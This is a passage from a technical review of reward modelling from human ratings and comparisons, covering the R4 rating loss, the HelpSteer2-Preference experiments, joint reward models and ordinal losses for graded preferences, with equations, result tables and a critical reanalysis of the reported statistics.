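cut off at 0 and 1, where $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. Kharyal and colleagues used a value of 1.0. If the first clip's return is higher by 0.5, the soft ranks are 0.75 and 0.25. If it is higher by 1 or more, they are exactly 1 and 0, and training stops widening the gap. A pair classifier, by contrast, keeps widening the gap for as long as people agree about the pair.

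The soft ranks are also flat when the model has two clips in the wrong order by more than 1. That pair then has no effect on training, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is steepest for such pairs. The model has to correct these mistakes through other clips with similar features. R4 averages the loss over 64 draws at each update, which makes it more likely that some draws help. The amount of smoothing matters, but a wide range of values can work. On a task of balancing a double pendulum, 83% of the runs with $\tau$ between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

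Without boundaries, the number of classes can change during training. Early on, when nearly all behaviour is bad, a rater can use several classes for different degrees of badness and merge them later. This avoids some of the class imbalance that caused problems in the earlier method. Drawing one clip per class also gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. But if a class has only one clip, that clip appears in every draw, so a mistake in rating it does far more damage than a mistake in a class of fifty.

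R4's loss, like the earlier rating loss, ignores whether a behaviour was any good, because adding 100 to every return changes none of the ranks. Yet in a summary for general readers, Kharyal and colleagues repeat the objection that comparisons cannot show whether either behaviour was any good. In the online experiments, a small penalty on large rewards keeps the predictions near zero, but that zero point is unrelated to what the person called good.

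### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that score every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower class. They call the set of solutions "complete", because it leaves out no such reward, and "minimal", because it contains no others. The proof needs these assumptions:

- A fixed true reward determines the return of every clip.
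- The person sorts clips into classes by that return and never makes a mistake.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward.
- The sorting procedure gives exact ranks.

With exact ranks, the loss on a draw is zero only if the model correctly orders the clips in that draw, and every pair of clips from different classes can appear together in some draw. The true reward orders all these pairs correctly, so it is always a solution.

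A second theorem relaxes the last assumption. It allows each soft rank to be off by up to $\delta$, and counts a reward as a solution if its loss is at most $\delta^2$. The result still holds for three or more classes if

$$\delta < \frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2},$$

which is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. Beyond this limit, a reward that swaps two neighbouring clips could have a loss low enough to pass.

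Even a "minimal" set of solutions can be large. In the example with true returns of 0, 20, 80 and 100, the true reward has zero loss under R4, but so does the reward that gives both neutral clips 50, and even one that gives the better neutral clip 20 and the worse one 80. R4 stops the loss from erasing differences within a class, but the ratings give no information about those differences. Which solution training finds depends on the network and on the other clips. The theorem also covers only the rated clips, so it gives no guarantee about the new behaviour a policy will produce.

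The theorem gives no guarantee when raters are inconsistent. If a person's standards rise and they rate a later clip lower than a worse earlier one, the true reward has a positive loss in any draw that contains both, and a wrong reward may fit better. If the person gives two practically identical clips different ratings, there may be no reward with zero loss. Changing the classes during training helps only if someone notices that the standard has changed and sorts the old ratings accordingly.

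The earlier rating loss lacks this guarantee, but learning from comparisons can provide it too. If a pair classifier were trained on every pair of clips from different classes, its loss could approach zero only if it ordered all those pairs correctly, so it would lead to the same set of rewards.

### The pairs that ratings imply

R4 uses nothing from a rating except which clips it puts above or below others, and that is also what comparisons record. If a person rates 100 clips and puts 20 in each of five classes, there are 10 pairs of classes and 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of clips for each, which makes 4,000 ordered pairs. The other 950 possible pairs are within a class and have no order. For $N$ ratings with $n_k$ clips in class $k$, the number of ordered pairs is

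$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(N^2 - \sum_k n_k^2\Big).$$

The number of ordered pairs falls when the classes are uneven. With 80 clips in the worst class and five in each of the other four, 100 ratings imply 1,750 pairs.

These pairs are not independent, so they carry much less information than 4,000 separate comparisons could. The 100 ratings carry at most 232 bits, while 4,000 independent yes-or-no answers could carry 4,000 bits. When the clips are spread evenly across the classes, a clip rated one class too high is tied with the 20 clips already in that class, which it should rank below. It is also wrongly ranked above any better clips among the 19 left in its correct class.

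### Tests on recorded behaviour

The clearest test of the new loss used fixed data, so both rating methods learned from the same recordings. Kharyal and colleagues recorded an agent while it trained on the true reward in three simulated tasks. These were Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, the double pendulum, and Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner. A simulated labeller rated the recordings by their true returns, using four classes for the first two tasks and six for the third. Each class had the same number of recordings. The researchers then trained reward models with each loss and used them to train new agents, running each method five times.

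| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, earlier loss | p-value, final return | p-value, whole learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

The last column compares the areas under the learning curves, which are larger when an agent learns quickly. R4 had the better average on both measures in every task, and on each task one of the two differences was significant at the 5% level. After a correction for six tests, only the difference in area for the double pendulum would remain significant. The results are consistent enough to suggest a real advantage, but five runs are too few to measure its size. The experiments also used perfectly balanced classes and error-free ratings, which suit R4's assumptions.

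Kharyal and colleagues then added errors to the double pendulum ratings by moving some clips up or down one class at random. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as the earlier method with 10% changed. This is a large difference in robustness, but the errors were mild. Random errors of one class partly cancel out over many clips, while a person whose standards rise makes errors in the same direction. On Reacher, R4's results were similar with different numbers of classes, while the earlier method's results varied considerably.

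### Tests while the agent learned

Six further tasks, from the DeepMind Control Suite, had the agent collecting new experience while a simulated labeller judged some of it. R4 competed with White and colleagues' method and with three that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE reuses the agent's old experience by recalculating its rewards whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds training pairs that nobody has judged, labelling them with the reward model's own confident predictions. QPA asks mainly about the current policy's recent behaviour. These were the average final returns over five runs:

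| Task | R4 | Earlier ratings | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 achieved a significantly higher final return than all four competing methods on four tasks, and learned significantly faster than all of them on three. Their p-values support the claim about learning speed on only one task, Humanoid. On each of the other five tasks, the difference in learning speed between R4 and at least one competing method does not meet their significance threshold of 0.0125, which they set to allow for four comparisons per task.

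The p-values for final returns also look too small for five runs. For Walker walking, R4 scored 737 with a standard deviation of 173, and QPA scored 627 with a standard deviation of 199. The published p-value is 0.005, but five values per method would give about 0.4. The published p-values for this and several other comparisons are consistent with about 50 values per method, which suggests that the test treated several episodes from the end of each run as independent. If each run is counted once, Humanoid is probably the only task where R4 clearly beat every rival. R4 still had the highest average on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin.

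The earlier rating method's score of 77 on Walker is surprisingly low, because White's research group had reported average returns of 606 to 798 for it on Walker, depending on the number of classes. The settings differed, so the gap doesn't show an error, but it is a reason to doubt that the 77 reflects what the method can do.

A high final return doesn't always mean a more accurate reward model. On Cheetah, R4 produced the best policy, but PEBBLE's learned reward agreed better with the true ordering of the runs, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

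### Was the contest fair?

All methods had the same budget of judgements, and a comparison counted as one judgement even though it shows two clips. The labeller therefore assessed twice as many clips for PEBBLE, SURF and QPA as for R4. Measured in human time, this budget favours comparisons. At the speeds that White and colleagues recorded with two rating classes, 100 ratings take about 7 minutes and 100 comparisons about 11.5, though rating on a finer scale would probably be slower.

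The budget favours R4 because a rating on a 17-class scale can carry up to 4.1 bits of information, while a comparison can carry at most one. R4's simulated labeller had a scale of up to 17 classes for the first 40 ratings and about ten classes afterwards, and it never made a mistake. Few people could use 17 classes consistently, so the results with simulated ratings are weak evidence of how many human judgements R4 would save.

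R4 also made more queries early in training than later. To pick clips, it sorted the 50 most recent runs by predicted return, drew a third of its choices from the top 30% and the rest from the other runs, and cut a 50-step clip from each chosen run. Half the time it cut the clip at random, and otherwise it took the 50 steps with the highest predicted return. The rival methods kept their usual settings, with evenly spaced queries, and most of them chose clips for which their reward models' predictions were uncertain.

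An ablation on three tasks, Walker walking, Cheetah running and Quadruped walking, tested how much these choices contributed. On two of the three tasks, R4 did about as well without either of them. Either one alone was enough to maintain its performance, and using both brought small further gains. Kharyal and colleagues also tested the rival methods with R4's question schedule, and their results stayed similar or got worse. The schedule is therefore unlikely to explain R4's lead. R4's method of choosing clips could still account for part of it, because the rival methods kept their own.

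The experiments did not include a pair classifier trained on the pairs that the ratings imply. Every comparison-based method tested learned from separate pairs, so R4 differed from them in both the data and the loss. Its advantage may come mostly from the many ordered pairs that ratings provide. If so, the Bradley-Terry loss would have worked about as well on the same ratings.

### Ratings from people

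In a pilot study, five people, two of them authors, each rated between 100 and 200 recordings of Reacher. They could skip recordings and choose any number of classes from three to ten. For each person, Kharyal and colleagues trained a reward model on 100 randomly chosen ratings and repeated the training five times. R4 did better than the earlier rating method, and on average its policies were about as good as those from perfect simulated ratings. The human ratings were far from perfect. Recordings in different classes often had similar true returns, and each person spread ratings unevenly across the classes in a different way.

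A larger study had eight participants and added Hopper, the one-legged robot. Participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes, with an average of 6.6 on Hopper. Kharyal and colleagues again found that R4 matched or beat the earlier method, and participants described rating as easy and not stressful. This is encouraging because R4's theorem assumes that raters make no errors. But the sample was small, and participants did not also make comparisons, so the study cannot show which format they would have found easier or which would have produced better policies in the same time.

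The variety of scales also makes it hard to combine ratings from different people, because a 3 on a four-class scale and a 3 on a twelve-class scale mean different things. Kharyal and colleagues warn against comparing the raw numbers. R4 may have a simple way around this because it needs only an order. A program could take all the clips in each draw from one person's ratings, then train a single reward model on everyone's draws without needing a common scale. People who disagree about which clips are better would still give the model conflicting training data.

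## HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024: ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, had people rate pairs of chatbot answers and then compare them, and trained reward models on each kind of judgement. The robot studies could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the material, because none of them collected both ratings and comparisons of the same clips from the same people.

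### Why earlier data could not settle the question

By 2024, developers of language models were using two kinds of reward model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had trained pair classifiers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and the much smaller ArmoRM were regression models, which predict numerical ratings. Both ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

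A few months earlier, the NVIDIA team had argued for regression in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Like White and colleagues, they argued that ratings carry more information than comparisons. They added that rating qualities separately helps a model tell them apart. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a pair classifier may learn to reward length itself. A model that also has to predict wordiness can learn to distinguish it from helpfulness.

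Their results could not show that the format was responsible. Starting from Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, they reached a RewardBench score of 88.8 with the HelpSteer2 ratings and 73.9 with Anthropic's published comparisons. But the original HelpSteer data, which also consisted of ratings, gave 66.1, so the gap between the two sets of ratings was larger than the gap between the HelpSteer2 ratings and the comparisons. HelpSteer had one annotator per answer and HelpSteer2 had at least three, and the prompts and answers differed too.

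Converting ratings into comparisons does not solve the problem, because two answers with equal ratings have no winner. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that pair classifiers trained on converted ratings performed rather poorly, but reported no figures.

### How people judged the answers

The HelpSteer2 data contained 10,681 prompts, nearly all from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Each prompt had two answers from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models from several generations. The contractor Scale AI provided about 1,000 annotators in the United States, and at least three of them judged each answer.

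An annotator first rated both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or chose "neither response is valid", and wrote a justification. The six preference options did not include a tie because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences.

The guidelines defined the grades by how the two answers differed. "Slightly better" was for answers that followed the instructions equally well and were equally correct, but differed in clarity or formatting. If there was no other difference, annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter answer. "Much better" was for cases where one answer was correct and the other was wrong.

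The researchers coded the preferences from −3 to 3, averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and rounded the result. They dropped about 10% of the pairs because even these three judgements differed by more than 2. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair with the judgements −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

### What the two kinds of label have in common

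Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size. Kappa for the graded comparisons was 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 after. The final kappa for the helpfulness ratings was 0.791.

Most of the apparent advantage for comparisons comes from the filtering. Agreement was 0.465 for the initial helpfulness ratings and 0.489 for the unfiltered comparisons. Dropping the pairs with an average of zero removed many on which people were split, and the ratings had no such step. With the other filtering but not this step, agreement on the comparisons was 0.843. The limit of 2 on the spread was also stricter for comparisons, because 2 points are a third of their scale (−3 to 3) but half of the ratings' scale (0 to 4).

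The ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. Preferences correlated with differences in helpfulness ratings at 0.90, and 93.4% of strong preferences were for pairs whose ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference. Comparisons therefore recorded distinctions that a five-point scale missed, although the rule about preferring shorter answers may have produced some of them.

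The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how well the formats agree in general. The same people rated and compared the answers in one sitting, and someone who has just rated two answers 4 and 1 is unlikely to prefer the second.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had used separate groups. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. All the answers came from one small language model, Alpaca-7B. Combining the judgements of three people per item gave these results for 500 pairs, in percent:

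| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Second rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. Outright reversals made up 14.2%, and in the rest one format gave a tie and the other did not. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins would agree on about 33% of pairs, so the actual agreement of 40.6% is only slightly better than chance.

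The difference in format may not be the main reason the ratings and comparisons disagree. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the combined judgement of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree about 63% of the time. People using the same format therefore disagreed about as much as the two formats do, although two combined labels ought to agree somewhat better than one person and a combined label. Five answers from the same small model are often hard to tell apart, whereas the two answers in HelpSteer2 always came from different sources.

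Some disagreements came from how people approached the task. In one pair, those who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also had people rate both answers in a pair together. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different result from the separate ratings. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so their ratings were already partly comparative.

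### Four losses for one pair

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer a score of $r_w = 2.0$ and the other answer a score of $r_l = 1.0$. People rated the answers' helpfulness 4 and 1, respectively, and called the preferred answer much better, which counts as a strength of $m = 3$.

The regression loss for each answer is the squared error, $(r - y)^2$, where $r$ is the model's score and $y$ is the rating. It is 4 for the first answer and 0 for the second, an average of 2. Training raises the first score towards its rating of 4 and leaves the second score unchanged.

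The other three losses depend only on the gap between the scores:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l) = 0.313,$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l - m) = -\ln \sigma(-2) = 2.127,$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l) = 3 \times 0.313 = 0.940.$$

Meta introduced the margin loss in *Llama 2* (2023), where it improved accuracy mainly on pairs of clearly different quality. Lambert reports that Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at larger scale, and that most developers still reduce graded comparisons to a plain winner and loser. Wang and colleagues devised the scaled loss, which has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the data three times. These are the three losses for other gaps and labels:

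| Predicted gap | People's judgement | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| 3 | Much better | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

When one answer is strongly preferred, the margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart even if the model already ranks the pair correctly. At a score gap of 3, it pushes about 3.5 times as hard as the scaled loss. If the model has the pair badly wrong, the scaled loss pushes almost three times as hard as the margin loss, so it focuses training more on serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to handle annotation errors better, because people make more of them on pairs that differ only slightly.

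Both losses assume that "much better" is worth exactly three times "slightly better". Statistical models of graded answers can instead estimate the spacing between grades from the data.

### Results on RewardBench

All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs in four categories, and the overall score is the average of the four category scores. One category, Chat-Hard, tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a good one.

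| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Pair classifier, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Pair classifier, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Pair classifier, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
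| Scaled loss, started from regression on helpfulness | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The last model led a public list of more than 140 on 1 October 2024. To produce it, the researchers took the change in the network's weights between the regression model and the final classifier and extended it in the same direction:

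$$\theta = \theta_{\text{regression}} + 1.52\,(\theta_{\text{classifier}} - \theta_{\text{regression}}).$$

They found the factor of 1.52 by trying many values.

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points. If all 2,985 pairs counted equally, a score of 93% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The researchers also chose learning rates and saved versions of each model partly by their RewardBench scores, so all the scores are probably a little too high. The 1.2-point gap between the ordinary and scaled losses is better evidence that the strength of a preference is useful, but this gap also comes from only one reported model per loss. However, *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several losses on a different collection of comparisons and found the ordinary one best overall.

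Combining the formats helped only when the model was trained on ratings first and comparisons second. A regression model that started from the scaled classifier scored 92.2, below the 93.0 of regression alone. The classifier's scores on RewardBench ran from about −34 to 3, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so regression began with very large errors. In the other order, continuing from the regression model with comparisons made by people gave 93.7. Comparisons derived from the ratings gave only 92.9, so the gain depended on the comparisons people had made.

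### How well matched the data were

Wang and colleagues describe their study as the first head-to-head test on adequately matched data. The prompts and answers came from the same pool, but the regression models made two passes over roughly 20,300 rated answers, while the pair classifiers made one pass over 6,766 pairs, or 13,532 answers. The regression models therefore processed about three times as many answers and used three times as much computing.

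The classifiers overfitted after one pass over the data, so more passes would not have helped them, though more answers might have. But they had the advantage of cleaner data. Restoring the pairs on which people disagreed widely lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using every judgement instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. The researchers did not report a regression model trained only on the answers in the 7,118 filtered pairs, so it is unclear whether the difference in data favoured regression or the classifiers.

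The pairs that averaged zero could also have stayed in the data as ties, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. In HelpSteer2, the regression model learned from two nearly equal answers that both rated, say, a 3, while the pair classifier learned nothing from them.

Annotators rated both answers on five qualities before comparing them, which probably made them compare more carefully than if they had only read the answers. The ratings may therefore have improved the comparisons, and the study does not show what someone collecting only quick comparisons would achieve.

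RewardBench may have favoured the pair classifiers, because it scores models on picking the better of two answers. Bansal and colleagues found that the format of a test can change the result. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often people preferred the chosen answers to those of a stronger model. When people compared the answers, the ratings-trained model raised this rate by 5.3 points and the comparison-trained model by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model lost its lead. The gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

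With these reservations, the results support the researchers' conclusion that the format "does not matter too much" for accuracy, at least for careful judgements like these. The format does affect how scores can be interpreted. A regression score of 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so a developer can discard all training examples below some threshold. The best pair classifier's scores have no such meaning, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

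### Training policies with the reward model

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further in several ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms that use one. Versions of GPT-4 judged the results on three benchmarks, and higher is better on each:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
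|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on comparisons derived from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO on people's comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| PPO, older regression reward model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO, best new reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE, best new reward model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The two DPO results are the clearest sign that it is worth asking people to compare answers instead of converting their ratings into comparisons. The two PPO results are less informative about formats, because the older reward model also started from a different language model and had a much lower RewardBench score. The researchers did not train a policy with the new regression model alone, so the study does not show which format leads to better policies.

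The training algorithm made a far larger difference. With the same reward model, the model trained with REINFORCE scored 26 points higher on Arena Hard than the one trained with PPO. The researchers' version of REINFORCE draws four answers to each prompt and credits each answer with its score minus the average score of the other three. The subtraction cancels the constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined. PPO relies on a learned estimate of the expected score, and the researchers suspect that errors in this estimate lowered PPO's result.

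REINFORCE also made answers about 27% longer on average. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, which suggests that longer answers don't fully explain the improvement, but GPT-4 was the only judge.

### One model with two outputs

Instead of training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards, a reward model can learn from both at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached two outputs to the same language model. Zhang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Let $f$ be the model's internal features for an answer. One output, with weights $w$, gives a single score and learns from comparisons. The other, with weights $v_k$, predicts the rating $y_k$ for each quality $k$. The loss is the sum of the two familiar ones:

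$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(w \cdot (f_w - f_l)\big) + \sum_k (v_k \cdot f - y_k)^2.$$

The outputs affect each other only through the shared features. The comparisons and ratings can cover different answers, so a developer can add a small set of ratings to a large set of comparisons.

A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings scored 71.0 on RewardBench with its comparison output, against 64.2 for an ordinary pair classifier. Training on comparisons improved the scores from predicted ratings even more. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average of the predicted ratings scored 79.9, against 66.0 for regression without the comparisons. However, a plain average gives verbosity the same weight as correctness, although in HelpSteer2 correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness and verbosity only 0.06. Regression alone would probably have done better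 with suitable weights.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on both the ratings and the 40,000 comparisons, scored 89.0. A model ten times its size, trained on the same ratings but not the comparisons, scored 88.8.

When a policy is trained against an imperfect reward model, its score can keep rising while its answers get worse. The more important result is that the joint model avoided this decline in tests on the same kind of prompts as in training. Answers kept improving with the joint model, whereas with an ordinary pair classifier they improved at first and then got worse. The researchers measured quality with a separate, larger reward model in place of human judges. Training a pair classifier and a regression model separately and averaging their scores was less reliable. It helped in reinforcement learning, but did worse than the pair classifier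 alone when choosing the best of many answers, because the weak regression model made the averaged score less accurate.

Their explanation is that an answer must be good in several respects to score well. The supporting proof assumes that ratings and comparisons broadly agree about which answers are better. This assumption holds for HelpSteer2 but would be doubtful for judgements as inconsistent as those Bansal and colleagues collected.

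### Reward models in 2026

The leading closed developers publish few details of their reward models, so most evidence about current practice comes from companies that publish their training methods. Those methods still use human comparisons, but training a network to output one score is no longer the only way to use them.

NVIDIA later moved towards generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its next data set, which contained over 40,000 human comparisons and was used to train both ordinary and generative reward models. In 2024, models trained to write people's justifications and then choose had scored only 88.1 on RewardBench, and leaving out the justifications raised this to 90.0. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA instead trained a much larger generative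 model by reinforcement learning, using HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena. It chose a generative model because several studies had found that such models judge unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models do and are harder for a policy to exploit.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar model to compare every pair of answers that the policy gives to a prompt. For each pair, the model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, rates the helpfulness of each and then ranks them. This takes a lot of compute because sixteen answers make 120 pairs, each with a written assessment, whereas a pair classifier would score each answer once.

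The choice between single-score and generative reward models also depends on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-score models were more accurate at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

Other rewards do not depend on a model of human preferences. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and a program combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics as three parallel sources of reward, and notes that rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them.

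Developers also mix these sources. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes combining fixed rules, trained reward models that score finished answers, and generative reward models. Rules are precise but cover only what a programmer can specify. Generative models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

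## Comparisons that record how much better

The margin and scaled losses in the HelpSteer2 experiments fix the distances between grades in advance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) proposes estimating these distances from people's answers instead, using ordinal regression. This is a standard statistical method for answers that have an order but no known distances between them, such as mild, moderate and severe.

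### One gap and several thresholds

The reward model scores each answer separately, as in a pair classifier, and the method uses the gap $s = R_1 - R_2$. A set of thresholds cuts the number line into bands, one for each grade. The person perceives the gap with some noise and gives the grade of the band in which the noisy gap falls. With grades numbered from 1 for the lowest, and thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \dots$ between them, the probability of grade $k$ is

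$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - s),$$

where the lowest grade has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. Training uses the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model.

Suppose there are five grades, the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the two answers score 2.0 and 1.0. The last column shows how strongly each reply would change the gap between the two scores in training, with positive numbers for widening and negative numbers for narrowing.

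| The first answer is | Probability | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 4.7% | 3.05 | −0.95 |
| Slightly worse | 13.5% | 2.00 | −0.77 |
| Equally good | 19.5% | 1.63 | −0.44 |
| Slightly better | 35.4% | 1.04 | +0.11 |
| Much better | 26.9% | 1.31 | +0.73 |

The loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 1.25, halfway between its two thresholds. If the model predicted a gap of 3, this loss would narrow it, whereas the margin and scaled losses would still widen it.

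Afsharrad and colleagues call margins and weights heuristic because neither comes from a model of how a person chooses a grade, and because developers have to pick the numbers by hand and do so again whenever the grades change. They make the same complaint about soft labels, which replace each grade with a chosen probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The criticism is a little too broad for margins, because the ordinal loss for the highest grade in the example, $-\ln \sigma(s - 2)$, is the margin loss with a margin of 2. Unlike the margin loss, the ordinal loss learns the margin and gives the middle grades an upper limit.

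If the model can put every training pair in the right band, multiplying all scores and thresholds by a larger number always lowers the loss, so training would never settle. The researchers therefore penalise large thresholds. They also tested a symmetric version, with thresholds mirrored around zero, and an asymmetric one. Swapping the two answers should only reverse the grade, so asymmetric thresholds can represent little more than a bias towards the answer in one position. A third version, the all-threshold loss, sums a penalty for each threshold based on which side of it the score gap falls.

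### How well it worked

Afsharrad and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using seven grades from −3 to 3. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, and tested on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another test of whether a model prefers the better answer. Averaging their results over the six combinations of data set and starting model gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
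|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric model had the highest average in 7 of the 12 settings. Its lead over the best heuristic is small, and the other two ordinal versions did no better than margins or weights. Each result comes from a single training run, and differences between runs may be as large as the symmetric model's lead. The asymmetric version scored more than three points lower than the symmetric one, although it should nearly match it because it adds only three free thresholds to a network with billions of parameters.

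These results leave out the plain pair classifier, which appears only in a separate comparison on RewardBench. There it made 433 errors, and the symmetric ordinal model made 282. When the plain classifier was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. Part of this difference may come from scale, because the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would make its average error ten times smaller without correcting any mistakes. The error count is also hard to reconcile with the main results. With 282 errors in 2,985 pairs, the ordinal model would be right 90.6% of the time, but only one of its four category scores is above 90%.

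A model with thresholds can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers then added thresholds to finished models trained with the other losses, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. They conclude that thresholds and scores have to be learned together. However, they fitted the added thresholds to the pairs the finished models had trained on, where the gaps were probably too wide. Fitting them to fresh pairs would have been a fairer test.

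HelpSteer2 annotators could not choose a tie, so the middle grade also doesn't mean what the model assumes. Pairs received this grade when their average judgement rounded to zero, so many of these "equal" pairs are ones on which people disagreed. Afsharrad and colleagues used 9,125 pairs, about 2,000 more than Wang and colleagues, and the difference matches the number of pairs that had rounded to zero.

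### What to do with ties

The plain Bradley-Terry model gives no probability to a tie, so developers often throw tied pairs away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar answers. Christiano and colleagues instead counted a tie as half a win for each clip, but their model cannot predict how often people will call a tie.

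In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$, below which a judge cannot perceive a difference:

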